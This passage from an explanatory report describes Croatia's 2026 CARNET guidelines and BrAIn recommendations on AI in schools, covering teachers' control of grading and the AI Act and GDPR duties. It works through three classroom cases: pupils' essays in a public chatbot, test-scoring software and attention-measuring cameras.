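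The recommendations cover digital technology and well-being in general, including cyberbullying, online gradebooks and the value of a board game. They are written for pupils, parents, teachers, support staff, principals and public institutions. The guidelines deal with AI in teaching, learning and assessment, and CARNET based them on European and international policy as well as the study.

**Teachers.** The advice to teachers is in the BrAIn project's *Kako primjenjivati digitalnu tehnologiju u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih* ("How to use digital technology in education for the well-being of children and young people"). It is openly optional: teachers should read the whole list and choose what suits their work. Some of the items are quite specific:

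- Keep personal and sensitive information out of chatbots, and remind pupils to do the same.
- Label any teaching material that AI produced or helped to produce.
- Ask pupils which AI tools they use and for what, try the tools out with them, and help them judge the results.
- Have pupils tell their teachers when they have used AI for a task and state it in the work itself.

To follow the third item, a teacher of Croatian could ask the chatbot that most of the class uses a question about a set novel, then have pupils look for passages that support or contradict its answer. The fourth is harder to put into practice, because pupils may expect a lower grade if they are honest. Merkaš and colleagues do not say what should happen to a pupil who keeps quiet. They leave such matters to school rules and assume that most schools already have rules on digital technology and AI tools, which looks optimistic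 given how many teachers in the study wanted clear guidelines. Yet they also urge teachers to press for such rules and to let the people who will have to follow them help write them.

The advice is looser on grading than the guidelines are. Merkaš and colleagues list grading among the tasks AI can help with, next to lesson plans and quizzes, but don't add that the teacher must make the final decision. They also don't offer the subject-specific examples that teachers lacked. They suggest that teachers find out what their colleagues use, set up groups to share good practice and problems, and tell the school clearly which tools they need. This is probably the quickest way to learn in a school with several AI enthusiasts, but it is less helpful to a physics teacher in a small school where nobody else uses AI.

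**Support staff.** Under the same title, the BrAIn project also gave advice to the psychologists, librarians and other specialists who work in schools alongside teachers. It advised them to talk with pupils about unethical uses of AI in schoolwork, but much of the advice concerns life away from the screen, such as encouraging exercise and hobbies like reading, painting and board games. It also advised them to make sure pupils know they can report cyberbullying directly to support staff, to watch for pupils who need assistive technology, and to look for suitable tools with parents and teachers.

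Staff are also supposed to pass on most of the advice for pupils. Pupils should check what a chatbot tells them against reliable sources and use AI to help with their work, not to replace their own effort. They should also draw up a daily plan for using technology and media. A form teacher can spend a class period on how pupils feel during and after using technology. This is one of the few places where the advice addresses well-being directly rather than through rules about safe use.

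Merkaš and colleagues advise support staff to explain to parents why a family needs rules on technology and why each child needs individual limits. They advise teachers to remind parents to open e-Dnevnik, the online gradebook, with their own login rather than the child's, and to ask parents to let children report their grades before looking them up. They want parents to supervise a little less here so that children become more independent and families have more to talk about. The advice offers less to the 87 per cent of parents who wanted insight into their children's use of AI. A form teacher may devote a parents' meeting to the recommendations, and support staff can run a short workshop there, but neither would let parents see what their children have asked a chatbot.

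**Principals.** Several of these items involve the principal. Support staff should bring principals, teachers and pupils together to write and revise the school's rules on responsible behaviour online. The school should also have a protocol for cases in which pupils run into risks online, and its staff should push for one if it doesn't. Teachers should encourage the school to hold short, practical workshops on particular tools, and support staff should tell the principal what equipment and training colleagues need.

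**Public institutions.** Merkaš and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, including privacy, need measures beyond individual decisions. A teacher can keep pupils' names out of a chatbot but can't negotiate how its maker handles data. Merkaš also calls infrastructure "an ethical condition" because, without reliable devices, internet, technical support and trustworthy tools, responsible use will remain uneven across schools.

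## April 2026: what the guidelines say and how binding they are

Teachers in the well-being study had asked for clear guidance, and CARNET responded with guidelines that deal only with AI. This account of their content is based on three official summaries: CARNET's announcement, Cedefop's news item, which has the most detail, and Croatia's note to the Council of the European Union. The Croatian text may include points that all three omit.

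### Who wrote the guidelines, and when

CARNET lists three bodies behind the guidelines: itself, the Catholic University of Croatia and the Commission for the Ethical Application of Digital Technologies. It names no individuals, unlike the February recommendations, which list all fourteen of their authors.

CARNET's announcement names the ethics commission but does not state who appointed it, who its members are or whether it had to approve the text. Cedefop and the Croatian note do not mention it, and it is not one of BrAIn's listed partners. The commission's independence matters because CARNET is building AI products for the same schools it advises. An outside body with the power to object would be a much stronger check on that conflict of interest than a panel chosen by CARNET.

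The guidelines draw on the 2024/2025 pilot study and on what CARNET calls existing European and international policies, which it does not list. The AI curriculum for the last two grades of secondary school, which CARNET dates to August 2026, gives some idea of what people in the project were reading. Its sources include the European Commission's 2022 ethical guidelines, a new edition from 2026, and UNESCO's descriptions of the AI skills that pupils and teachers need. It is unclear which edition of the Commission's guidelines CARNET used, and this matters because the first came out before ChatGPT.

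April is the more likely publication date, as both CARNET's announcement and the Croatian note support it. In mid-March, the headline of CARNET's *Digital technologies and artificial intelligence are increasingly present in education* (2026) still mentioned the need for "clear guidelines", which would be odd if CARNET had published them a few weeks earlier. Cedefop's February date may be when the text was finished, or Cedefop may have confused the guidelines with the recommendations.

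Two other texts have similar names. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI policies that lists *Smjernice za učinkovitu primjenu umjetne inteligencije u osnovnoškolskom i srednjoškolskom obrazovanju* ("Guidelines for the effective use of artificial intelligence in primary and secondary education"). The title of CARNET's 2026 guidelines has "responsible and pedagogically grounded" instead of "effective". The database entry could refer to the 2026 guidelines under a loose title, a draft of them or an earlier document, and it is unclear which. CARNET's *Guidelines for introducing artificial intelligence into the educational environment* is a separate document. It is reading material for an online course, and parts of it are written for readers who work at a university.

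### Benefits and risks

Cedefop lists four benefits that the guidelines recognise:

- personalised learning, in which software adapts material or tasks to each pupil
- less administrative work for teachers
- learning analytics (statistics on how pupils are doing) and early warnings about pupils who are falling behind
- assistive technology, which makes lessons accessible to more pupils

The recommendation system that CARNET is building also includes personalised learning and early warnings. According to CARNET's project description, it will also show pupils how their results compare with those of their peers and alert parents and school staff to "behavioural deviations". The future priorities that Cedefop takes from the guidelines include smart recommendation systems, more personalised learning, stronger AI literacy, limits on overuse and continuous training for teachers.

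The guidelines also identify five risks. People may be unable to see how an AI system reached a decision. Large-scale data collection threatens privacy. Results may be biased or unfair. Generative AI makes cheating easier. Pupils may come to depend on the technology and think less critically, and their well-being may suffer.

Some of the benefits carry several of these risks. An early-warning system, for instance, needs a steady supply of data about every child, such as grades and absences. It may flag pupils from one background more often than others, and the teacher who receives the warning may be unable to find out what caused it.

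Even an accurate system of this kind produces many false alarms. In a school where 20 of the 400 pupils are heading for failure, the system might catch 16 of them and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of the other 380, which is 19 pupils. More than half of its 35 warnings would then be wrong. A teacher who knows the children can pick out the false alarms in an afternoon, but if the school acts on the warnings automatically, 19 families will be wrongly told that their child is failing. This is a practical reason for the guidelines' emphasis on human oversight.

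### The uses the guidelines approve

Under the guidelines, teachers should use AI only where it clearly adds educational value, and the use should be critical, supervised and ethically guided. Teachers therefore don't need a reason to leave AI out of a lesson.

Cedefop lists four groups of approved uses. The first is lesson planning and differentiated teaching, which means adapting a lesson to pupils at different levels. A teacher might ask a chatbot to shorten a text about the water cycle for pupils who read slowly. The second is project work, research and creative work. A class making a podcast about its town could use AI to suggest interview questions and then choose among them.

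The third is practice and feedback in basic skills, such as extra exercises on fractions or comments on a paragraph in English. The fourth is accessibility. Cedefop's example is speech-to-text, which lets a pupil who struggles with writing dictate an answer. This is probably the easiest use to defend, because in most subjects the pupil still has to know the answer.

In its note to the Council of the European Union, Croatia distinguishes "pedagogically guided use" from "unregulated automation". The same software can be used either way. Practising fractions with an app is guided use if the teacher looks at pupils' mistakes before planning the next lesson, but it becomes automation if the app chooses the exercises for a month without anyone checking.

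"Clearly adds educational value" is a demanding standard, but none of the summaries includes a test for it. One teacher may think a chatbot's instant feedback obviously helps, while another may think pupils learn more by waiting a day for a comment from somebody who knows them. Both would be following the guidelines. The well-being study did not measure learning, so it can't show which teacher is right.

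Supervision is also difficult where pupils use AI most. Many use chatbots for homework, when no teacher is present. The guidelines can affect that use only indirectly, through the tasks teachers set and the habits pupils learn in class.

### What each group has to do

Teachers are the main audience, but Cedefop also reports expectations for four other groups:

| Group | What the guidelines expect | Example |
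|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Enough competence to use AI meaningfully | Spotting a wrong answer in a worksheet that AI drafted |
| Pupils | Learning to use AI responsibly, transparently and ethically | Writing under an essay which tool they used and for what |
| School leaders | Safe, equitable and lawful use across the school | Checking that pupils without a paid account are not at a disadvantage |
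| Policymakers | Suitable regulation and safeguards for data | Deciding what a supplier may do with pupils' work |
| Parents | Guidance, so that they can understand and take part | Hearing at a parents' meeting how their child's class uses AI |

The examples are illustrations and do not come from the guidelines.

Parents are the only group in the table who receive guidance but have no tasks of their own. Cedefop does not say who should give them this guidance, so the job will probably fall to form teachers. Guidance is also less than parents in the study wanted, which was to see how their own children use AI.

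Everything else in the guidelines depends chiefly on teachers' competence, which has to come from training. The summaries mention no minimum amount of training, whereas teachers in the curriculum trial had to attend at least one session.

It is hard for school leaders to make AI use equitable, because the town or county often decides whether schools have money for licences. A principal can at least make sure that no graded task depends on a tool that only some pupils can afford.

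### The assessment rule

The clearest rule in Cedefop's summary is that teachers must keep control of the final evaluation when they use AI in assessment. AI may help them by generating tests, providing feedback and offering learning analytics.

To see where that line falls, it helps to know that Croatian curricula distinguish three kinds of assessment. CARNET's curriculum of August 2026 describes them all:

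- *Assessment for learning* takes place while pupils are still working. They receive comments that help them improve.
- *Assessment as learning* has pupils judge their own work and progress.
- *Assessment of learning* comes after a period of teaching, establishes what a pupil has achieved and normally ends in a grade.

The curriculum recommends AI feedback to support assessment for learning and assessment as learning, with careful monitoring by the teacher. CARNET says this care is needed because AI systems used in assessment count as high-risk under the AI Act, which brings extra legal duties. A chatbot may therefore comment on a draft, but the teacher decides the grade for the finished essay.

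Cedefop reports that the rule is meant to ensure fairness and accountability and to prevent bias from "over-automated grading". A teacher can take into account, for example, that a pupil missed two weeks through illness. When a parent disputes a grade, someone at the school has to be able to explain it. A grading system trained on fluent essays may mark down a pupil who understands the subject but writes simple sentences.

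The word "over-automated" allows for some automation. A quiz program that counts correct answers looks harmless, because the teacher wrote the answer key and sets the score needed for each grade. Software that reads essays and enters grades in the gradebook on its own clearly breaks the rule. A system in which AI proposes a grade and the teacher confirms it falls between these two and is harder to judge.

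That case matters because teachers are short of time. A teacher who spends ten minutes on each of 100 essays needs almost 17 hours, while confirming proposed grades after a one-minute glance at each takes less than two. The teacher has the final say either way, but if they only glance at the essays, the software has in effect done the grading. The teacher has real control only if they read the work and are willing to disagree with the proposed grade. A simple safeguard is to decide on the grade before looking at the AI's suggestion.

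Teachers who use an AI-drafted test unchanged also hand over part of the evaluation to the software, because the questions determine what counts as knowing the subject. The rule works best if teachers revise the draft.

The February recommendations are looser on grading than the guidelines. Teachers who have both should follow the guidelines on grading, because they are more specific and closer to the law.

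### One lesson from planning to grading

An invented example shows how the rules work together. A geography teacher has a class of 26 first-year secondary school pupils. They will spend two lessons on the December 2020 Petrinja earthquake, write a short report on why it did so much damage, and take a test the following week.

The teacher starts with the aim, that pupils can explain how an earthquake's depth, the ground and the buildings affect the damage, and then considers where AI would help. Pupils read a map of the tremors on paper, because AI would add nothing to that task. Some of them find the textbook hard, so the teacher has a chatbot write a simpler explanation of seismic waves, corrects one mistake in it, and notes on the handout that AI helped to produce it, as the February recommendations advise.

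The teacher has to check a tool before pupils use it themselves. CARNET's August curriculum tells teachers to study a tool's terms of use, its settings for security, privacy and data protection, and whether it suits the pupils' age. The curriculum covers the AI course, but this advice is sensible for any subject. In this class, some pupils are below the minimum age in the chatbot's terms, so the teacher runs it on the classroom screen and the pupils decide together what to ask.

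The class asks why the earthquake was so destructive and gets six reasons. In pairs, pupils look for each reason in the textbook and in published earthquake data, and mark it as confirmed, contradicted or not found. A Croatian event suits this exercise because chatbots tend to know less about Croatia than about larger countries. One pupil who has trouble writing dictates notes with a speech-to-text program.

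Pupils then write their reports. Four volunteers let the teacher put a paragraph into the chatbot, without names or personal details, and the class discusses the comments on the screen. One comment usefully points out a claim with no evidence, but another suggests replacing a correct figure with a wrong one. This is assessment for learning, and the teacher is there to catch bad advice before anyone acts on it.

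At the end of the report, pupils state whether they used AI at home, and for what. The grading criteria, which the teacher explained before the work began, cover how a pupil checked information as well as the finished text. The August curriculum recommends this approach for the AI course, with teachers looking at how and why a pupil used AI, whether the pupil verified the results, and what the pupil contributed.

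The teacher asks the chatbot for twelve test questions. Two cover material the class never studied and one has the wrong answer in the key, so the teacher keeps the other nine and adds one about the map. A summary of the results shows that most pupils got the question on depth wrong, which is a good reason to explain depth again. The teacher reads all 26 reports, decides the grades and enters them.

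One pupil's report has no statement about AI and is far more polished than the pupil's earlier work. The guidelines treat cheating as a risk and call for pupils to be open about their use of AI, but the summaries contain no procedure for this situation. The teacher can ask the pupil to explain the report in person, which at least shows how much of it the pupil understands. What happens if the pupil can't explain it depends on the school's own rules, if it has any.

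### A "regulatory instrument" without penalties

In its note to the Council of the European Union, Croatia called the guidelines the country's "first official regulatory instrument" for AI in classrooms. CARNET describes them more modestly, as a framework with concrete recommendations for teachers.

CARNET's description is the accurate one. CARNET has no power to issue an ordinance. The note mentions no penalty, inspection or body that would enforce the guidelines. Cedefop also reports that the guidelines call on policymakers to provide an appropriate regulatory framework, which implies that the guidelines are not that framework.

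The setting helps to explain the stronger wording. Croatia submitted the note as an information item under "any other business" for a meeting of EU education ministers on 11 and 12 May 2026, and used it to present BrAIn as an approach that other member states could copy. The word "official" is still accurate, though "regulatory" is not. The earlier ethical guidelines came from Brussels, and Croatia's media regulator and UNICEF published the 2024 handbook, so the 2026 guidelines are probably the first text from an institution under the education ministry written specifically to guide the use of AI in class.

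According to the note, the guidelines also ensure compliance with the GDPR and the AI Act. Teachers can learn from guidelines what the law requires, but guidelines cannot ensure compliance, which depends on what the school does with pupils' data and which systems it uses.

Because these are guidelines, a school commits no offence by ignoring them. They set conditions for using AI but don't require anyone to use it, so a teacher who never uses AI is still following them.

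Going against the guidelines becomes a legal problem when the same act also breaks a binding rule. If a teacher pastes essays with pupils' names into a public chatbot, data protection law applies. If a school lets software decide grades, it is answerable under the ministry's ordinance on assessment and possibly under the AI Act. If a primary school class uses chatbots on phones without the school's approval, it breaks the phone rules. Following the guidelines can help a school avoid all three problems, but the legal obligations come from these other rules.

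The guidelines can influence schools even without penalties. CARNET, which trains teachers, can base its courses on them. A principal settling a dispute among teachers can cite the national guidelines, and so can a parent who learns that a program graded a child's essay. A school board can also make the assessment rule binding on its teachers by adopting it.

CARNET calls the guidelines the basis for putting the AI course into practice, which might give it more influence over schools that teach the course, but the connection looks loose so far. The August curriculum for the last two grades lists about thirty sources, including advice on AI from the education agency of the US state of Vermont, but not CARNET's guidelines from four months earlier.

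### Who revises the guidelines

CARNET calls the guidelines a "living document" and promises to update them regularly as the technology and knowledge about it develop. That is sensible, since advice about today's chatbots can be out of date within a year. Ordinances change more slowly because the minister has to adopt an amendment and publish it in the official gazette.

The announcement does not specify who will revise the guidelines, how often, or who will have a say. CARNET is the obvious candidate while the BrAIn project lasts, and new versions could use results from the main well-being study. The project ends in September 2029, and CARNET has not announced who will maintain the guidelines after that. The ethics commission's role in revisions is as unclear as its role in the first version.

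Frequent updates also cause problems for schools. The procedure for changing an ordinance is slow, but it leaves a public record of what changed and from what date, whereas CARNET can revise a guideline by putting a new file on its website. A school that copied a passage into its rules in May 2026 may not notice that the passage has changed, and teachers may follow different versions. Numbered versions with a short list of changes would solve most of this, but CARNET's announcement doesn't mention them.

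### What schools have to decide for themselves

The summaries contain no age limits, list of approved tools or penalties for cheating, though schools will face questions about all three almost immediately.

Age matters most in primary schools, whose pupils are between six and fifteen. The guidelines set no common age limit that parents could cite, so each school can make its own rule. One school may restrict AI in the lower grades to demonstrations by teachers, while a neighbouring school may let ten-year-olds type questions into a chatbot.

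Choosing **tools** takes more work. CARNET's overview of AI tools is not an endorsement, so schools still have to check the tools themselves. CARNET's online course text suggests testing a tool under controlled conditions before introducing it widely, and writing a protocol for choosing tools, with criteria such as transparency, accessibility and compliance with the law. It also recommends a team that includes technical experts and legal and ethics advisers, and an ethics committee to oversee the use of AI. A village primary school with twelve teachers does not have such specialists, though a university may.

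More than 1,300 schools would also be checking many of the same products. A national review of the ten most popular tools would save them a lot of work and would probably be better, since a public agency can ask suppliers questions that a single teacher cannot. The argument against a national list is that it would go out of date quickly and that schools might stop considering whether an approved tool suits a particular class. A list with dates and conditions of use would reduce both problems.

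Cheating may cause the most disputes. One school may fail an essay that a chatbot wrote, another may have the pupil write it again, and a third may treat it as misbehaviour. Grades from the last years of primary school count towards admission to secondary school, so these differences can affect which school a child gets into. There is a case for leaving some freedom here, because the teacher knows whether a pupil copied a whole essay or only failed to mention some help with spelling. But a guideline could at least describe typical cases and a fair procedure for hearing the pupil. Only a binding rule can oblige every school to apply the same penalty.

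## The law behind the guidelines, applied to three classroom cases

CARNET's guidelines are voluntary, but the two European laws behind them, the AI Act and the GDPR, are binding. The GDPR has applied in full since 2018. The AI Act applies in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the stage that matters most for grading by sixteen months.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

Under the Act, the *provider* of an AI system develops it or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it professionally. A school that buys software is a deployer. *Etički i pravni vodič* (Bertel, Putz and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for teachers and school leaders, warns that a school that develops a system further becomes a provider and takes on more duties.

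The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The timetable for schools is now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for child sexual abuse material and for intimate images of people who have not consented | 2 December 2026 |
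| Duties for high-risk systems in education | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

*Akt o umjetnoj inteligenciji* (Fišić, 2026) lists bans, content labelling and AI literacy as duties that already apply to Croatian banks, employers and media too.

The literacy rule used to require deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Deployers now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. A principal who sends teachers to a suitable CARNET webinar and keeps a record of it has probably met the duty. The rule covers staff, so it does not require a school to teach pupils about AI.

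The transparency rules apply mostly to providers. According to *Obveze transparentnosti za AI sustave prema Uredbi o umjetnoj inteligenciji (AI Akt)*, a summary by the Croatian Employers' Association (HUP), the rules should let people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system or with content it made. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some texts that inform the public, but these categories don't include a worksheet on fractions. The February recommendations therefore go further than the law by advising teachers to label AI-made material.

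The newest ban covers "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. It binds the companies that offer them and anyone who uses them professionally. A pupil who makes such a picture of a classmate at home is not a deployer under the Act, so the school has to rely on its disciplinary rules and, where necessary, the police.

### High-risk uses and the exception for minor tasks

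Annex III of the Act, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its amended form, lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, or assigning people to schools
- evaluating what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their further learning
- assessing which level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitoring pupils during tests to detect prohibited behaviour

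The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do not materially influence a decision. The exception covers performing narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, finding patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples. A program that calculates a weighted average of a pupil's grades performs a narrow procedural task. A program that finds ambiguous wording in a teacher's exam improves finished work, as long as the teacher decides what to change.

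The exception never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their performance or behaviour. The Commission's example is software that assigns children to schools based on their address, siblings and parents' status. An early-warning system that predicts which pupils will fail also profiles them, so if it falls under one of the four uses, its maker cannot avoid the high-risk label by calling it a preparatory tool. CARNET's planned recommendation system may raise the same question.

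The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these classifications by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft in May. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a part on each of the four uses.

Schools that use a high-risk system will have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. They will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
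- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- enter relevant and sufficiently representative data, where the school controls the data
- stop using the system and report it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the school controls them
- tell pupils that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

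Public authorities must also check that the system is in an EU register, and may not use it if it isn't. Public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The 2026 amendments let them refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

None of this binds schools yet. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for education. The European Parliament and Council said the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, and providers would have struggled to comply without them.

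### What the GDPR already requires

Under the GDPR, the school is normally the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A software company that handles the data on the school's behalf is a *processor* and needs a contract that lets it use the data only as the school instructs.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. A public school can usually rely on its public task, since Croatian law requires it to teach and grade children, but this covers only the data it needs for that work. Consent is a weak basis for anything compulsory, because a pupil is hardly free to refuse a teacher.

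Under Croatia's law implementing the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16. Below that age, a parent has to agree. Nearly every primary pupil is under 16, as are many pupils in the first year of secondary school. The limit applies only where a service relies on consent to use the data. It is not a minimum age for using AI, and it does not replace the age limits in a chatbot's own terms.

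A school must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes how the data will be used, considers whether that use is necessary, and lists the risks and the measures to address them. New technology that systematically evaluates children will probably need one. The GDPR allows one assessment to cover several similar uses, so CARNET could prepare a shared one for popular tools.

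The GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are narrow, and the regulation's preamble advises against such decisions about children.

### Who enforces the two laws in Croatia

The Personal Data Protection Agency (AZOP) enforces the GDPR. A parent can complain to it directly, and it can order a school to stop using data unlawfully.

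Croatia has given the European Commission its list of bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, according to the Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation's *List of competent authorities under Artificial Inteligence Act notified*. Those bodies can request documents about an AI system when they need them for their work. A market surveillance authority checks the systems themselves, but it is unclear which Croatian body would do this for schools.

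Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office has generally supervised AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities still supervise the schools that use these systems.

### The Commission's new guidelines for educators

In 2026 the Commission also revised its 2022 ethical guidelines for teachers, which came out just before ChatGPT and whose main gap was generative AI. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* reports that the new edition covers generative AI and explains the AI Act and the GDPR. The new edition also warns that general-purpose tools were not designed for education and may lack suitable safeguards.

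The list of values has also changed since the first edition. Fairness and justified choice remain, academic integrity and trustworthiness are new, and "human dignity" replaces "humanity". Human agency is no longer on the list, but the questions for schools still include human oversight.

A Croatian teacher can use the new edition to find out which law applies to a tool, but it is not binding, and the Commission does not present it as guidance on enforcing the AI Act. CARNET's own rule on grading is easier to apply day to day.

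### Case one: named essays in a public chatbot

A teacher of Croatian has 28 essays on "A day I will never forget". To save time, the teacher pastes them, with the pupils' names, into a free chatbot and asks for comments.

The essays are personal data because of their content as well as the pupils' names. One pupil writes about a parent's illness and another about a first communion, and the GDPR gives extra protection to information about health and religion. The teacher is doing the school's work, so the school is responsible as controller, even if the principal knows nothing about it.

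The school's public task covers commenting on essays but hardly covers giving the pupils' names to a chatbot company, because the chatbot can comment on a paragraph just as well without them. With a private account, the school also has no contract with the company, which may keep the text or use it to train its models, depending on its terms and the account's settings.

Written consent from parents would not solve this, because they might feel unable to refuse and the school would still lack a contract. It also doesn't help if a pupil is over 16, because the consent age concerns children who use an online service themselves, and here the teacher is the user.

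If the teacher has already sent the essays, it is sensible to delete the conversation and tell the principal and the school's data protection officer. The school then has to judge whether sending them was a data breach. If it was, the school must report it to AZOP within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Next time, the teacher could remove the names, but the essays might still identify their authors. In a village with one bakery, an essay about the family bakery does. A made-up paragraph with typical mistakes is safer and can still start a useful class discussion. If the school wants to use AI on real essays, it needs a tool with a proper contract. Bertel and colleagues advise schools to check whether a tool's servers are in the EU and whether they can choose one that keeps data there.

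The AI Act adds few requirements if the teacher asks the chatbot only for comments that pupils can use. Asking it for grades would bring more, because the Act classifies evaluating learning as a high-risk use.

The guidelines expect school leaders to keep the use of AI lawful. In practice, the principal should tell teachers which tools they may use for pupils' work, because if a school bans public chatbots without offering an alternative, teachers will probably use them through private accounts.

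One alternative may be Microsoft's Copilot, which CARNET offered to teachers in the curriculum trial. tportal's *Novi standard?* (2026) reported in September that Microsoft had committed to privacy standards for AI in classrooms. The terms were to apply from 1 November to all schools that have contracts with Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating similar steps, while Google was holding back for the time being.

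Read literally, "all schools" includes Croatian ones, but it is unclear whether the agreement extends to Croatia. A ministry or public agency may also hold the contract on a school's behalf. A principal should ask CARNET for written confirmation before relying on the new terms. The terms cannot replace the school's own duties under the GDPR, and they do not cover a teacher's use of another company's free chatbot.

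### Case two: software that scores tests

A secondary school wants to buy a program that reads pupils' written answers in biology, awards points and proposes a grade.

The school should first establish what the program does and how teachers will use its results. Software that only compares ticked boxes with the teacher's answer key is probably not AI under the AI Act, because people have written all its rules, but a program that interprets sentences is AI. The European Commission counts AI that evaluates tests contributing to a final grade as high-risk, even if it only proposes grades. CARNET's August curriculum was therefore right to warn about AI in assessment, though some assessment tools, such as the grade calculator, are exempt.

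Practice tests are different. The Commission leaves out a pronunciation tool that gives pupils feedback and does not affect their grades. But it includes a learning assistant that gives pupils ongoing advice and also produces reports that teachers use for final grades. A school that buys a program for practice should therefore not use its scores for grading.

Using a general chatbot for grading could leave a school in a worse legal position. Under the Act, a deployer that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use becomes its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, a school that routinely has a chatbot grade essays could take on duties meant for software companies. The chatbot's original maker would normally have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

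A school that buys the program in January 2027 has no high-risk duties under the AI Act, because these begin on 2 December 2027 for new systems. A system already on the market by then is exempt from them until its maker significantly changes its design. However, if the system is intended for public authorities, which probably include public schools, its provider and the school must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

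A pupil who started grammar school in September 2026 will finish in the summer of 2030, and an old, unchanged program could score that pupil's tests for all four years before the duties apply. Frequent updates may bring the duties forward, since some will probably count as significant changes.

The GDPR already fills part of this gap. The school needs a contract with the supplier and most likely an impact assessment, and the program must not decide important grades alone. A teacher's quick click on "confirm" may not satisfy that last rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. The case concerned loans, but the reasoning fits a school where teachers almost always accept the proposed grade.

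The school can also write the coming duties into the contract, including how long the supplier must keep logs. The Act sets a minimum of six months and ties the period to the system's purpose. If the supplier deletes the logs after six months, the record of a November test will be gone by the end of May, just before teachers settle the final grades. The school should therefore ask the supplier to keep logs for the whole school year plus time for complaints.

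CARNET's guidelines are most useful here because they have called for teachers to keep control of the final evaluation since April 2026, well before the AI Act makes oversight of such systems compulsory. Ideally, the biology teacher would mark a sample of tests without seeing the program's scores and then compare the results. If they often differ, the school will know there is a problem before any pupil gets a wrong grade.

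### Case three: cameras that measure attention

A vendor offers a primary school cameras that watch pupils' faces and show the teacher how attentive each child is.

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025, and the July 2026 amendments did not postpone it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions for the ban to apply: someone sells or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, this happens at work or in education, and the purpose is neither medical nor safety-related. The Commission adds that the system must use biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture or voice.

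The cameras meet all these conditions under the Commission's interpretation, which lists using emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest and attention as a banned practice. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also gives monitoring students' attention as an example. EPALE's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education* also mentions motivation. The ban applies to both the vendor and the school, even if parents consent, so the school should turn down the cameras.

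The vendor may come back with a different description of the product:

| The vendor's new description | How the ban applies |
|---|---|
| The cameras only record where pupils look | Tracking gaze is allowed if the system draws no conclusion about emotions. A score for interest or attention would bring the problem back. |
| The cameras protect pupils' mental health | The safety and medical exception does not cover general well-being, or systems for detecting burnout or depression. |
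| The cameras detect tiredness | Fatigue is a physical state and falls outside the ban, but it can be hard to tell from boredom. |
| The teacher sees only an average for the class | The software would probably have to assess each face first, so the average is unlikely to help. |

Some of these answers are uncertain. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. The emotions listed in the Act's preamble do not include attention, but they are only examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is also unclear how the ban treats a system that recognises emotions only as a secondary function.

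Even a version that the ban did not cover would have to comply with the GDPR. The school would have to show that it needs to film and analyse children all day to teach them, although a teacher can already see who has stopped listening. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 decision in which the Hungarian data protection authority told a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. One of the authority's concerns was that employees were in a weak position to object, which is at least as true of ten-year-olds.

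The ban does not cover software that works without biometric data, such as a program that infers a pupil's mood from a written diary or one that looks for sudden changes in grades or absences. These programs may still profile pupils, and the GDPR applies to them in full.

CARNET's guidelines make little difference here, since the law already forbids the product. Their test of clear educational value is more useful for the diary program, which a school could lawfully buy but might decide its pupils are better off without.

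## May to December 2026: what Croatia did next

Less than three weeks after CARNET announced the guidelines, Croatia presented BrAIn to the EU's education ministers. In its note for the meeting, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 6 May, Croatia named five gaps for the project to close. Pupils had no structured way to learn about AI, teachers needed continuous training on a large scale, and education policy needed more research behind it. Schools also needed a way to use AI that respected children's rights and privacy, and the country wanted its own AI infrastructure. Croatia offered to share its curriculum, guidelines and technical solutions with other member states.

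Ministers do not make decisions on information items, so the presentation gave BrAIn publicity but no official approval. The project's next visible step was to extend its AI course.

### The course up to the end of secondary school

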